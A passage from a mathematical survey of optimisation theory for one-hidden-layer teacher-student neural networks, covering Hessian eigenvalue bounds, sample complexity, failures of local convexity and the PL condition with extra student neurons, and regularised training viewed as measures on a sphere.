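where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. So Ĥ(W) is positive definite whenever the difference is smaller than the eigenvalue at the teacher. Part of the difference comes from sampling. For a fixed W, Ĥ(W) averages N independent random matrices, and a relative error of ε takes on the order of d/ε² samples, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the teacher. The rest comes from the distance between W and V.

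The result covers every activation function σ with three properties:

- The slope σ'(z) is never negative and grows no faster than some power of |z|.
- A measure of nonlinearity, ρ, is positive.
- σ either has a bounded second derivative or consists of finitely many straight pieces.

To define ρ, let z be a standard Gaussian number and s > 0 a scale, and set α_q = E[σ'(sz) z^q] and β_q = E[σ'(sz)² z^q]. Then

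ρ(s) = min{β_0 − α_0² − α_1², β_2 − α_1² − α_2², α_0α_2 − α_1²}.

The first term is the mean squared error left after fitting the slope σ'(sz) with the best linear function of z. The second is the same error for z σ'(sz), and the third matters only for the sampling error. The slope is constant if σ(z) = z and linear if σ(z) = z², so the first term is zero in both cases. This is consistent with the Hessian being singular for these two activations.

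For ReLU all three terms equal 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091, the smallest eigenvalue at an orthonormal teacher. For tanh, ρ is 0.049 at s = 1. It drops to 0.00018 at s = 0.1, where almost every input falls on the nearly straight middle of the curve, and to 0.00005 at s = 10, where the curve is flat for most inputs. (Zhong and colleagues list these values under the sigmoid, but a sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, and the average slope they give at s = 0.1 is 0.99, which fits tanh.)

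### The two condition numbers

The teacher enters through the singular values s_1 ≥ … ≥ s_k of V, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of VᵀV. The theorem requires linearly independent teacher neurons, so that s_k > 0 and k ≤ d. It uses two ratios,

κ = s_1/s_k and Π = (s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_k)/s_k^k.

(Zhong and colleagues write λ for Π.) Both equal 1 if the teacher neurons are orthogonal and equally long. For a plain sum of ReLU neurons, the theorem states that with high probability all eigenvalues of Ĥ(W) lie between

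c_1/(κ²Π) and c_2 k,

where c_1 and c_2 are positive constants, provided that

- ‖W − V‖ is at most a constant times ‖V‖/(k²κ⁵Π²), and
- N is at least d k²κ⁸Π² times a power of log d.

Other activations add factors that depend on ρ and s_1. For an orthonormal teacher, the two eigenvalue bounds are a constant and a multiple of k, which matches the true values of 0.091 and about k/4. The sample size is then k²d up to logarithmic factors. At the teacher, Ĥ has rank at most N, so at least kd samples are necessary. The linear dependence on d is therefore unavoidable, and the theorem's sample size is within a factor of about k of the best possible.

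For other teachers Π can be very large, because it is the product of the k ratios s_i/s_k. If one singular value is 1 and the others are 2, κ is only 2 but Π is 2^(k−1). For fifty singular values spaced evenly from 1 to 2, Π is about 2.3 × 10^8.

Π comes from a change of coordinates. In the coordinates t_i = v_i·x, each neuron depends on only one coordinate, but the Gaussian is stretched, with widths s_1, …, s_k along its axes. Zhong and colleagues replace its density with that of a round Gaussian of width s_k, divided by Π so that it never exceeds the true density. The curvature is the average of a square, so a smaller density can only lower it. Under the round Gaussian, the coordinates are independent, as they are for an orthogonal teacher, and the curvature is at least ρ. Converting the student's movements to the new coordinates reduces the lower bound by a further factor of κ².

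The bound is fairly tight for two neurons. For unit ReLU neurons at an angle θ of at most 90 degrees, κ and Π both equal 1/tan(θ/2), so the bound at the teacher is 0.091 tan³(θ/2). The exact eigenvalue, (θ − sin θ)/(2π), is at most 2.4 times as large.

With many neurons, the bound can be far below the true smallest eigenvalue. For k orthogonal ReLU neurons, one of length 1 and the rest of length 2, the bound falls like 2^(-k), but the smallest eigenvalue is still 0.091 because the slope of a ReLU neuron depends only on its direction.

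If the teacher's directions are well separated, the smallest eigenvalue for ReLU is not exponentially small in k. The slope of ReLU is ½ + ½ sign(z). The first term contributes an odd function of x to the change in output, and the second an even one. The product of these functions averages to zero, so H(V) is at least a quarter of the Gram matrix for absolute-value neurons. Zhou and colleagues' lower bound for that matrix, which is of order Δ³/k³ for directions at least Δ apart, therefore also holds for H(V) up to a constant factor. The bound covers linearly dependent teachers too, so H(V) is positive definite for them. Zhong and colleagues remark that positive definiteness fails for such teachers, but for ReLU only their bound fails, and the teacher with three neurons at 120 degrees is a counterexample to the remark.

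### Why the proof needs fresh samples and a smooth activation

The eigenvalue bounds hold with high probability for any one student chosen independently of the samples. After a step of gradient descent, the student depends on the samples, so it could have moved to one of the few places where the bounds fail for those samples. Zhong and colleagues therefore draw a new set of samples for every step.

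If m and M are the lower and upper eigenvalue bounds, a step of size 1/M multiplies the squared distance to the teacher by at most 1 − m/M. Reaching relative accuracy ε therefore takes on the order of (M/m) log(1/ε) steps. Each step uses fresh samples, so greater accuracy requires more data even though the labels contain no noise. Zhou and colleagues also use fresh samples at every step in their finite-sample theorem for students with extra neurons.

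Zhong and colleagues prove this rate by writing the gradient at W as an integral of the Hessian along the line from V to W, so the eigenvalue bounds must hold along the whole line. They place closely spaced anchor points on the line, apply the theorem at each one, and show that the Hessian changes little between them. This step requires the activation to have a bounded second derivative, which is true of squared ReLU and tanh but not ReLU.

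For ReLU, at almost every W, no sample lies exactly on a neuron's hyperplane, so Ĥ(W) consists of the Gram term alone and has no negative eigenvalues, however poorly the student fits the data. Any negative curvature is concentrated at kinks, where a neuron's hyperplane crosses a sample and the gradient jumps by an amount proportional to the error on that sample. Integrating Ĥ misses these jumps, so the theorem's bound on the Gram term does not establish that the empirical loss is convex.

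### ReLU and noisy labels with a single set of samples

*Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by not using Ĥ. The labels are the teacher's outputs plus random noise of typical size ν, and gradient descent uses the same N samples at every step.

The population loss is strongly convex within a distance of order s_k/(Πκ³k²) of the teacher's weights V. This follows because the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at V is at least of order 1/(Πκ²), and the Hessian changes by at most order κk²/s_k per unit of distance. Distance is measured in the Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean length of all the weights together.

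They then show that the empirical gradient is close to the population gradient at every W in this ball at once. The difference is at most of order

k^(5/2) √(d log N/N) (‖V‖_F + ν).

The proof covers infinitely many students by bounding the difference on a fine grid and controlling how much it changes between grid points. This technique is adapted partly from *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (2016), which proves that the gradient and Hessian of many non-convex losses converge uniformly once the samples outnumber the parameters by a logarithmic factor. Because the bound holds throughout the ball, it also applies to students that depend on the samples, so the proof doesn't need fresh samples.

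At each step, the population gradient moves the student towards the teacher, and the sampling error can push it away by only a limited amount. After T steps of size η from the starting point W_0, the squared distance to the teacher is at most

(1 − cη/(Πκ²))^T ‖W_0 − V‖_F² + C Π²κ⁴k⁵ (d log N/N)(‖V‖_F² + ν²),

where c and C are constants. The first term decays exponentially. The second is a statistical error that only more data can reduce.

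The statistical error stays positive even if ν = 0, which is an artefact of the proof. Without noise, the teacher fits every sample, so the empirical gradient is zero at V. The error remains because the proof uses the same bound on the gradient difference throughout the ball. A bound proportional to the distance from V would remove it.

The required sample size is again linear in d up to logarithmic factors, but it is multiplied by Π⁴κ¹⁰k⁹(‖V‖_F² + ν²)/s_k². In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, with k = 5 and singular values between 1 and 2, this multiplier is at least 2.5 × 10^11, not counting an unspecified constant. Gradient descent nevertheless converged at an exponential rate with d = 10 and 5,000 noiseless samples, or 500 per input dimension. With noisy labels and d = 10, 25 and 50, the error depended on N/d roughly as the theorem predicts.

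### Classification with cross entropy

Fu, Chi and Liang (2018), in *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy*, proved that the empirical loss itself is strongly convex near the teacher for a different task, binary classification. Their network averages k sigmoid neurons to output a number p(x) between 0 and 1. The teacher's p(x) is the probability that x has label 1 rather than 0. The loss is the cross entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the student's probability for the observed label.

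The Hessian keeps its Gram form after this change. At the teacher's weights, the second derivative σ'' is multiplied by the label minus p(x), which averages to zero. This leaves the Gram matrix with each input weighted by 1/(k² p(x)(1 − p(x))). The weight is at least 4/k², so the smallest eigenvalue is at least 4ρ/(k²κ²Π). The weight grows without bound as p(x) approaches 0 or 1, which makes the sampling error harder to control than with squared error. The theorem assumes teacher neurons of length at most 1.

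Because the sigmoid is smooth, Fu and colleagues can bound the difference between Ĥ and H throughout a ball of Frobenius radius proportional to ρ/(√k κ²Π). If N is at least of order d k⁵ log² d (κ²Π/ρ)², the empirical loss is strongly convex throughout this ball with probability at least 1 − d^(-10). Gradient descent can then reuse the same samples at every step.

Gradient descent converges exponentially to a point near the teacher rather than to the teacher itself, because the labels are random and the teacher's weights do not exactly minimise the loss on a finite sample. The ball around the teacher contains exactly one critical point of the empirical loss, and its distance from the teacher shrinks like √(d log N/N).

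Fu and colleagues checked this for k = 3 and d = 15, 20 and 25 by running gradient descent from 20 random starts on each of 50 sets of samples. With enough samples, the 20 runs usually ended at the same point, with a standard deviation below 10^-4.

For an orthonormal teacher, where κ = Π = 1, the three guarantees compare as follows, up to constants and logarithms and with ν² no larger than k:

| Result | Activation and labels | Samples | Starting distance | End point |
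|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | smooth, exact labels | k²d, new at each step | 1/k² (spectral norm) | the teacher |
| Zhang and colleagues | ReLU, noisy labels | k¹⁰d, reused | 1/k² (Frobenius norm) | within k³√(d/N) of the teacher |
| Fu and colleagues | sigmoid, random 0/1 labels | k⁵d, reused | 1/√k (Frobenius norm) | a critical point within k^(9/4)√(d/N) of the teacher |

### How many samples recovery takes in a simulation

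Zhong and colleagues tested the dependence on d with squared ReLU neurons, σ(z) = max(0, z)². The teacher had k = 5 neurons, whose weight matrix had singular values 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, and each neuron's output was multiplied by a random sign. They varied d from 10 to 100 and N from 1,000 to 10,000, with ten trials per setting. They counted a trial as a success if, once student neurons were matched to teacher neurons, each student was within 1% of its teacher and had the right sign.

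The smallest N at which all ten trials succeeded was roughly proportional to d. Gradient descent started from a tensor-method estimate of the teacher. It reused the same samples throughout because the algorithm worked well without fresh ones, which suggests that only the proof needs them. The experiment supports the linear dependence on d but does not test the dependence on k, κ or Π, which were the same in every trial.

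### Assumptions that practice does not meet

All three theorems assume Gaussian inputs. Their explicit constants depend on this assumption because the proofs use the independence of perpendicular components of x. The hyperplane argument for positive definiteness at a ReLU teacher works for any input distribution with finite variance and a density that is positive everywhere.

*Learning and generalization of one-hidden-layer neural networks, going beyond standard Gaussian data* (Li, Zhang and Wang, 2022) extends the analysis to mixtures of Gaussians and proves linear convergence to a critical point. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions* (2018) covers more general inputs, but replaces the squared error with a new loss built from estimated derivatives of the input density.

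The student must also start inside the radius. For five orthonormal neurons, the radius of Zhang and colleagues is a small constant divided by 25. Random unit vectors in high dimension are nearly perpendicular to the teacher neurons, so a random student starts at a distance of about √10 ≈ 3.2 from the teacher. *Excess Risk of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks in Teacher-Student Settings* (2022) first uses noisy gradient descent to bring a student neuron close to each teacher neuron, and then applies a local theorem of this kind.

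All three theorems also need more samples than parameters. But *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee, 2017) proves a linear convergence rate with fewer samples than parameters, for differentiable activations and from a suitable initialization.

Finally, the student must have exactly as many neurons as the teacher, which is unknown in practice. With even one extra neuron, H has zero eigenvalues at aligned minima, which leaves no margin for sampling error, however large N is.

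## Extra student neurons: counterexamples to convexity and the PL condition

When the student has more neurons than the teacher, at least two student neurons are aligned with the same teacher neuron at every aligned minimum without zero neurons. One such pair is enough to make local convexity, one-point strong convexity and the PL condition fail.

### Flat directions that leave the set of minima

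Take one teacher neuron v of length 1 and two ReLU students, w_1 = αv and w_2 = (1 − α)v, with α strictly between 0 and 1. Both students are active on the same half of the input space. If they move by u_1 and u_2, the output on that half changes by (u_1 + u_2)·x to first order, so the curvature along the movement is

u·Hu = E[((u_1 + u_2)·x)²; v·x > 0] = ½ ‖u_1 + u_2‖².

The Hessian's quadratic form depends only on the sum of the two students' moves. The Hessian has eigenvalue 1 in the d directions where the students move together, and eigenvalue 0 in the d directions where they move by opposite amounts. Only one of these flat directions, which transfers length along v from one student to the other, runs along the set of minima. Moving in the other d − 1 directions raises the loss, but more slowly than quadratically.

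The same count works for larger networks. At an aligned minimum without zero neurons, the curvature along a perturbation depends only on k vectors, one for each teacher neuron. Each vector is the sum of the perturbations of the student neurons aligned with that teacher neuron. If the teacher's hyperplanes are all different, the equal-width Hessian is positive definite, so the flat directions are exactly the perturbations for which all k sums are zero. These form a space of dimension (m − k)d, while the set of minima has dimension m − k, so the remaining (m − k)(d − 1) flat directions leave the set. With 10 teacher neurons, 11 student neurons and 100 inputs, the student has 1,100 weights and 100 flat directions, of which 99 leave the set of minima.

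### Two students tilted apart

To find out how the loss grows in such a direction, let u be a unit vector perpendicular to v, and place the students at

w_1 = v/2 + εu and w_2 = v/2 − εu.

The two student neurons' weighted sums, w_1·x and w_2·x, add up to v·x. The difference ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(a + b) is zero if a and b have the same sign, and otherwise equals the smaller of |a| and |b|. The student therefore makes an error only where exactly one of its two neurons is active. This is the region |v·x| < 2ε|u·x|, a thin double wedge around the teacher's hyperplane.

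A random input falls in the wedge with probability about 4ε/π, and the error there is at most ε|u·x|. The loss averages the squared error, so it is of order ε² · ε = ε³. The gradient averages the error itself multiplied by x, so it is of order ε · ε = ε². The exact values are

L = ((1 + 4ε²) arctan(2ε) − 2ε)/(4π) ≈ 4ε³/(3π),

‖∇L‖² = 2ε² arctan²(2ε)/π² ≈ 8ε⁴/π².

At any given point, the PL condition can hold only with a constant μ no larger than ½‖∇L‖²/L. Here this ratio is about 3ε/π, which tends to zero as the students approach the minimum:

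| ε | Loss | ½‖∇L‖² | Largest μ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 × 10^-4 | 3.9 × 10^-5 | 0.094 |
| 0.01 | 4.2 × 10^-7 | 4.1 × 10^-9 | 0.0095 |
| 0.001 | 4.2 × 10^-10 | 4.1 × 10^-13 | 0.00095 |

The PL condition fails because no positive μ works in any neighbourhood of the minimum. Moving both student neurons by the same vector εu gives a loss of about ε². At ε = 0.01 this is about 10^-4, more than 200 times the loss from tilting them in opposite directions.

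If the students share the teacher neuron unequally, as αv + εu and (1 − α)v − εu, the loss is about ε³/(3πα(1 − α)) for small ε. This is larger than with equal shares but still cubic in ε.

The gradient norm in this example is proportional to L^(2/3). A gradient inequality near this minimum therefore needs an exponent of at least 2/3, so the exponent that Xu and Du proved for a single ReLU teacher neuron is the best possible. With one teacher neuron, the gradients with respect to w_1 and w_2 point exactly along u and −u, respectively. Gradient flow that starts at such a pair therefore only reduces ε, and the loss falls like t^-3 instead of exponentially.

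Zhou and colleagues give the same construction for their absolute-value network, where a student neuron outputs ‖w‖|w·x|. They place two student neurons on either side of a unit teacher neuron w\*, each at angle δ to it, and choose their lengths so that ‖w_1‖w_1 + ‖w_2‖w_2 = w\*. The loss is of order δ³, whereas a single student neuron of length 1 at the same angle has a loss of order δ².

The difference |a| + |b| − |a + b| is exactly twice the corresponding ReLU difference, so the loss is four times that of the ReLU pair with the same effective weights, or about 2δ³/(3π). At δ = 0.1 (about 6 degrees), this is about 0.0002, compared with roughly 0.005 for the single student. So neither the absolute value nor the factor ‖w‖ restores the missing curvature.

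### Three theorems for orthonormal teachers

Safran and colleagues proved that convexity and both of its common substitutes fail for ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs, orthonormal teacher neurons and any number of extra student neurons. Their theorems concern global minima where the loss is differentiable and every student neuron has a nonzero weight vector.

The first theorem assumes d ≥ 2 and finds a point with negative curvature in every neighbourhood of such a minimum. The proof starts with two students that share v and tilts them in the same direction, so that they stay parallel. With equal shares, both end up at (v + εu)/2. The students then move apart in opposite directions, perpendicular to their common direction and in the plane of u and v. Along this movement the curvature per unit length is

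−2ε/(π(1 + ε²)),

which is negative for every ε > 0.

Because the students are parallel, opposite moves cancel in the output to first order, so the Gram part of the Hessian contributes nothing. Any curvature must come from the term with σ'', which averages the error over the hyperplane where the students switch on. Both students output zero on that hyperplane, while the teacher's output is positive on half of it, so the student network's output is too low there. Spreading the two students apart raises it, which makes the curvature negative. With equal widths, the positive Gram part outweighs this effect close to the minimum.

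The second theorem shows that one-point strong convexity fails even if each student may move only perpendicular to its own position at the minimum. The counterexample is a pair tilted apart, as above, with a second teacher neuron in the role of u. For equal shares, the gradient's component along the displacement satisfies

∇L·(w − w\*)/‖w − w\*‖² = arctan(2ε)/π ≈ 2ε/π,

where w\* is the minimum at ε = 0. The gradient still points away from w\*, but it grows like the square of the distance, while one-point strong convexity requires at least linear growth. Their simpler example x²y² behaves better in this respect: near (0, 1), it is one-point strongly convex in the perpendicular direction.

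The third theorem uses the same pair to show that the PL condition fails, again even for perpendicular moves. The printed proof gives the loss as at least of order ε and the squared gradient as at most of order ε². But the first-order terms in the loss cancel, so the loss is actually of order ε³ and the squared gradient of order ε⁴. The ratio of squared gradient to loss is still of order ε, so the theorem holds. Like the first theorem, it requires at least two input dimensions so that the students can tilt apart.

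The failures extend somewhat beyond the theorems' assumptions. Safran and colleagues conjectured that their results hold for general teachers, and this is easy to check for these counterexamples at aligned minima. If every other teacher neuron has a matching student, their outputs cancel in the error, so the loss of the tilted pair does not depend on how the teacher neurons are arranged. The other students have nonzero gradients, but these are also of order ε², so the ratio of squared gradient to loss still tends to zero. The negative curvature likewise involves only the two students that share a teacher neuron.

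The counterexamples also occur near minima with zero neurons. A zero student neuron can grow slightly in the direction of any teacher neuron while another student neuron in that direction shrinks to compensate. Every neighbourhood of such a minimum therefore contains minima where the loss is differentiable, along with the counterexamples near them.

These results concern the plain squared loss. *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) cites the lack of local convexity and studies a regularised loss instead.

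### Why missing curvature rules out the PL condition

The failure of the PL condition follows from the count of flat directions alone, without any particular counterexample. Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, studied functions that are twice continuously differentiable near a local minimum. They proved that the following four properties are equivalent, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the constant μ and a smaller neighbourhood:

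- The PL condition holds.
- The excess loss is at least μ/2 times the squared distance to the set of minima (quadratic growth).
- The gradient norm is at least μ times that distance (an error bound).
- The set of minima is a smooth surface, and the Hessian has curvature at least μ in every direction perpendicular to it.

The last property is called the Morse–Bott property. Morse theory requires critical points to be isolated and non-degenerate. *Sharper Convergence Rates for Nonconvex Optimisation via Reduction Mappings* (2025) describes the Morse–Bott property as an extension of this theory to critical points that form smooth surfaces.

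The hard part of the equivalence is to show that the PL condition forces the set of minima to be smooth. In the teacher-student problem this step is unnecessary, because near a differentiable minimum the set is a flat piece of dimension m − k. The rest takes two lines. The PL condition implies quadratic growth with the same μ. For a step of length t in a unit direction n perpendicular to the set, Taylor's theorem then gives

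(t²/2) n·Hn + (terms smaller than t²) ≥ (μ/2) t².

Dividing by t²/2 and letting t shrink to zero gives n·Hn ≥ μ. So one direction that is flat to second order but perpendicular to the set of minima rules out every positive μ. For m > k and d ≥ 2, there are (m − k)(d − 1) such directions.

When the student and teacher have equal widths, the minima are isolated, so every direction is perpendicular to the set of minima. For an orthonormal teacher, the PL condition therefore holds near each minimum, by the same theorem, for every μ below the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, 0.091.

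The equivalence requires two continuous derivatives, which the loss has wherever no student neuron is zero. Rebjock and Boumal give a function with only one continuous derivative that satisfies the PL condition even though its minima form a cross. This is impossible for a function with two continuous derivatives, so x²y², whose minima also form a cross, must violate the condition at the origin.

Extra parameters alone do not cause the problem. Rebjock and Boumal consider the squared error of a smooth model with finitely many outputs. If some parameter values fit the data exactly and the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the parameters has constant rank near the exact fits, then the Morse–Bott property holds, however many parameters are redundant.

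In the teacher-student problem, the corresponding rank jumps. At a minimum, students that share a teacher neuron contribute the same derivative functions, so only kd of the md functions are independent. If the students tilt slightly, so that all their hyperplanes differ, all md functions become independent. This gives new ways of changing the output, but their effect is weak at first, so the loss grows in the extra directions, but more slowly than quadratically.

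### One-point convexity in most directions

Safran and colleagues also proved a positive result. Suppose that m is a multiple of k, and write p = m/k. At the minimum they study, each teacher neuron v_i has p students, all equal to v_i/p. Move each student perpendicular to its teacher by at most ε, and let g be the full list of displacements. Write G_i for the sum of the displacements around teacher i, and G for the sum of all of them. Then

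g·H(w)g ≥ ¼ ‖G‖² + (1/4 − 1/(2π)) (‖G_1‖² + … + ‖G_k‖²) − O(ε^2.5),

where H(w) is the Hessian at the displaced weights. The left-hand side measures the curvature along the line back to the minimum. If it is at least μ‖g‖² all along that line, integrating it gives the one-point inequality for the gradient.

The main terms are the equal-width bound applied to the sums G_i, because the Hessian at the minimum depends on nothing else. The proof then controls how much the Hessian changes between the minimum and w. Safran and colleagues illustrate the result with three cases, where curvature means the left-hand side divided by ‖g‖²:

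| Displacements | Curvature towards the minimum |
|---|---|
| One student per teacher neuron (p = 1) | at least about 0.091, as in the equal-width theorem |
| All p students around each teacher neuron move by the same vector | at least about 0.091p |
| The displacements around each teacher neuron sum to zero | tends to zero with ε |

Extra neurons help in the second case. When p students move together, their effects on the output add up, so the loss rises p times as much for the same squared displacement.

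The inequality also holds in most directions, in the sense that it tends to hold for a random displacement. If the students move independently, ‖G‖² and the sum of the ‖G_i‖² are both close to ‖g‖² on average, so the bound is about 0.34 before the error term, and exact cancellation has probability zero.

However, cancelling displacements span a fraction 1 − 1/p of the perpendicular dimensions, which is half for p = 2 and 90% for p = 10. A random direction still has substantial curvature because part of it lies in the remaining dimensions, where the loss curves strongly.

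Even if the displacement starts out random, gradient descent quickly removes the part with strong curvature and leaves the cancelling part. Take one teacher neuron and two students with equal shares. To leading order, the sum of the displacements decays like e^(-t) under gradient flow, while the size ε of the opposite tilts obeys dε/dt = −2ε²/π. Starting from ε = 0.05, after 10 units of time the sum has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000, but the tilts have shrunk by only about 24%. A run that starts in a good direction therefore turns towards the bad ones. The theorem describes early training near a minimum well, but its bound is close to zero in the late part of training, which determines the convergence rate.

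### The conjecture about the error term

The theorem does not determine the sign of the error term. In a cancelling direction the main terms vanish, so a negative error could in principle make the curvature negative. Safran and colleagues conjectured that, close enough to the minimum, the inequality holds without the error term and for displacements in all directions, not just perpendicular ones.

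They tested this numerically for k = 5, 10 and 20 and p = 2, 5 and 10. For each of the nine combinations, they drew 1,000 random Gaussian displacements with variance 10^-5. They also tested displacements in which one student in each group exactly cancels the others. The left-hand side exceeded the conjectured bound every time. The smallest curvature they found for cancelling displacements was about 80 to 3,700 times lower than for ordinary random ones, and the gap was widest at p = 2.

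The loss cannot fall below zero, so at a point of zero loss, any cubic term that dominates the loss along a ray must be positive. This explains the positive sign in the cancelling case. The conjecture has problems in other directions, where its two sides agree exactly to second order.

For k ≥ 2, move every student of teacher neuron v_1 by (a/p)v_2 and every student of v_2 by −(a/p)v_1, with a > 0. The students of each teacher stay parallel, so each group acts as a single neuron, v_1 + av_2 or v_2 − av_1. This rotates the two neurons by the same angle and lengthens them equally. The closed form for the loss gives

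L = ½(1 − 1/π)a² − a³/(3π) + O(a⁴).

The left-hand side of the conjecture is a² times the second derivative of this expression, which equals (1 − 1/π)a² − 2a³/π + O(a⁴). The right-hand side is exactly (1 − 1/π)a². For small a the left-hand side is smaller, so the inequality fails arbitrarily close to the minimum, even with equal widths.

Random sampling would almost never find this direction, because the second-order terms agree only if the component of G_i along v_j is exactly the negative of the component of G_j along v_i for every pair. In any other direction a positive second-order gap remains, and it outweighs the cubic term once the displacement is small enough.

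The counterexample depends on the constants. It uses the loss with a factor of ½, which matches the Hessian formula in the proof by Safran and colleagues. They define the loss without that factor, which doubles the left side of the inequality, and the example then satisfies it. The example also satisfies the inequality if both constants are reduced slightly, so it does not rule out a version with smaller constants, which would serve the same purpose in a convergence proof.

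No later work appears to prove or refute the conjecture. The weaker gradient inequality of Zhou and colleagues does not depend on it.

### Adding noise to gradient descent

Safran and colleagues wanted to use one-point convexity in most directions to prove convergence. They considered a general function with a global minimum w\* and assumed that, within a distance ε ≤ 1 of it,

g·H(w)g ≥ λ' ‖G‖²,

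where λ' is a positive constant, g = w − w\* and G is again the sum of all the displacements. The gradient must also change at a bounded rate, at most β per unit of distance.

Ordinary gradient descent could stall where G is close to zero, so at each step their algorithm adds a single small random vector to all the neurons. This shifts G by m times the vector, so G is unlikely to stay near zero. By the theorem, if the step size is small enough, the squared distance to w\* falls to a target δ or below. The failure probability is at most the number of steps times a quantity that decays exponentially in d.

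As stated, the theorem is false. A simple counterexample is the function

F(w_1, w_2) = ¼ ‖w_1 + w_2 − v‖²

with w\* = (v/2, v/2). Here g·Hg = ½‖G‖², so the assumption holds with λ' = ½. But the gradients with respect to w_1 and w_2 are always equal, and the noise is the same for both. The difference w_1 − w_2 therefore never changes. If the algorithm starts at (v/2 + c, v/2 − c) for some small nonzero vector c, the squared distance to w\* stays at least 2‖c‖², however long it runs.

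The proof correctly shows that a gradient step from a perturbed point reduces the distance to w\*, but it mistakenly leaves out the distance that the perturbation adds. In the counterexample, the gradient steps reduce only the common displacement and leave the difference w_1 − w_2 unchanged. Safran and colleagues suggest that separate noise for each neuron could improve the guarantee. In this example, however, separate noise would make w_1 − w_2 wander at random, and the gradient steps would not bring it back to zero.

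Ordinary gradient descent still minimizes the function F, converging exponentially to a point in its plane of minima. But the theorem's conclusion is convergence to one chosen minimum, which the assumption does not guarantee when the minima are connected. The teacher-student loss with extra neurons also has connected minima.

Even if the theorem were correct, it would give only a slow rate. It requires a step size below λ'δ²/(64β²), and each step reduces the squared distance by at most a fraction λ'²δ⁴/(4096β²), so the number of steps grows at least like δ^-4 log(1/δ). Reducing the target δ by a factor of 10 would take more than 10,000 times as many steps.

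## Regularised training: a PL inequality from positive kernels

With extra neurons, the PL condition fails because student neurons that share a teacher neuron can tilt apart while barely increasing the loss. Adding a penalty on the total size of the student neurons makes the loss grow quadratically with the angle of such tilts. *Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent* (Chizat, 2020) proved that for smooth features this penalty can restore the PL condition, with a constant that does not depend on the number of student neurons.

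### The student as mass on a sphere

A ReLU neuron with weights w outputs ‖w‖ ReLU(ω·x), where ω = w/‖w‖ is its direction. One can therefore describe it as a mass ‖w‖ at the point ω on the unit sphere. The whole student becomes a measure ν, which assigns a mass to each part of the sphere, and its output is

f_ν(x) = ∫ σ(ω·x) dν(ω).

For m neurons the integral is a sum of m terms, and a continuous ν describes an infinitely wide student. With the squared error, Chizat's objective is

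J(ν) = ½ E[(f_ν(x) − teacher(x))²] + λ · (total mass of ν), with λ > 0.

The output is linear in ν, so J is convex in ν. The midpoint in ν between two students is a network that contains the neurons of both at half their mass. Averaging the weights of two neurons instead moves them to a new direction, where the objective may be higher. Training the weights therefore remains a non-convex problem.

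Chizat trains the direction of each neuron and the square root of its mass. Ordinary weight decay leads to nearly the same problem. Neuron j, with output weight a_j, has mass |a_j|‖w_j‖. The weight-decay penalty ½(a_j² + ‖w_j‖²) is at least this mass, and equals it when |a_j| = ‖w_j‖. The framework also covers negative output weights by using one copy of the sphere for each sign.

### The optimality function and the two matrices

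Adding a little mass at direction ω changes J at the rate

Q_ν(ω) = E[(f_ν(x) − teacher(x)) σ(ω·x)] + λ.

At a minimum of J, this optimality function is nonnegative everywhere, because adding mass where it was negative would lower J. It is also zero wherever ν has mass, because removing mass where it was positive would lower J. Since J is convex in ν, any measure that meets both conditions is a global minimiser.

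The same function, Q_ν, also determines how neurons change during training. With Chizat's two step-size constants set to 1, a neuron at ω loses mass at the relative rate 4Q_ν(ω), and its direction moves with velocity −∇Q_ν(ω). Neither rate depends on the neuron's own mass, so two neurons that point in the same direction stay together.

Suppose that the minimum has masses p_1, …, p_k at directions ω_1, …, ω_k, and write Q for its optimality function. The interaction kernel K describes how small changes to these k neurons affect the output. Set

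ψ_i0(x) = 2√p_i σ(ω_i·x) and ψ_ij(x) = √p_i ∂_j σ(ω_i·x) for j = 1, …, d − 1.

Up to scaling, ψ_i0 is the change in output when neuron i grows, and the ψ_ij for j ≥ 1 are the changes when it turns in each of the d − 1 directions along the sphere. K is the kd × kd matrix of inner products E[ψ_ij ψ_i'j']. The local curvature H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of Q along the sphere at ω_i.

Chizat's non-degeneracy assumption has four parts:

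- J has a unique minimiser, and it consists of finitely many neurons.
- K is positive definite.
- Every H_i is positive definite.
- Q is zero only at ω_1, …, ω_k.

The condition on K makes the Hessian positive definite when student and teacher have equal widths. K compares changes to parameters, whereas the tangent kernel compares inputs. The conditions on H_i and Q are new and control the extra neurons.

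### Three kinds of error

For the squared error, the excess objective has an exact formula. If J\* is the lowest value of J and f\* is the output at the minimum, then

J(ν) − J\* = ½ E[(f_ν − f\*)²] + ∫ Q dν.

It follows from expanding the squared error around f\*. The cross term and the penalty combine into the integral of Q over ν, because the integral of Q over the minimiser, which would be subtracted, is zero.

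Now draw a small disc of angular radius τ around each ω_i, and call the students inside it cluster i. Let p̄_i be the cluster's total mass, ω̄_i its mean direction weighted by mass, and S_i the covariance matrix of its directions. The vector b collects the errors of the cluster means. For each cluster it contains

(p̄_i − p_i)/(2√p_i) for the size and (p̄_i/√p_i)(ω̄_i − ω_i) for the direction.

To first order, the clustered students affect f_ν − f\* only through b, because opposite tilts leave a cluster's mean unchanged. The first term of the formula therefore contributes ½ b·Kb.

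Near ω_i, Q is approximately ½(ω − ω_i)·H_i(ω − ω_i). The average of a quadratic function over a cluster is its value at the mean plus a term for the spread, so the second term of the formula penalises both the mean's deviation from ω_i and the cluster's spread. Let H be the matrix with blocks H_i for the directions and zeros for the sizes.

Chizat expanded the squared gradient in the same way. Each matrix in the objective reappears squared, which gives a lower bound on the ratio in the PL condition for each kind of error:

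| Kind of error | Excess objective | Half the squared gradient | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster means | ½ b·(K + H)b | ½ b·(K + H)²b | at least the smallest eigenvalue of K + H |
| Spread within clusters | ½ Σ_i p_i tr(S_i H_i) | ½ Σ_i p_i tr(S_i H_i²) | at least the smallest eigenvalue of any H_i |
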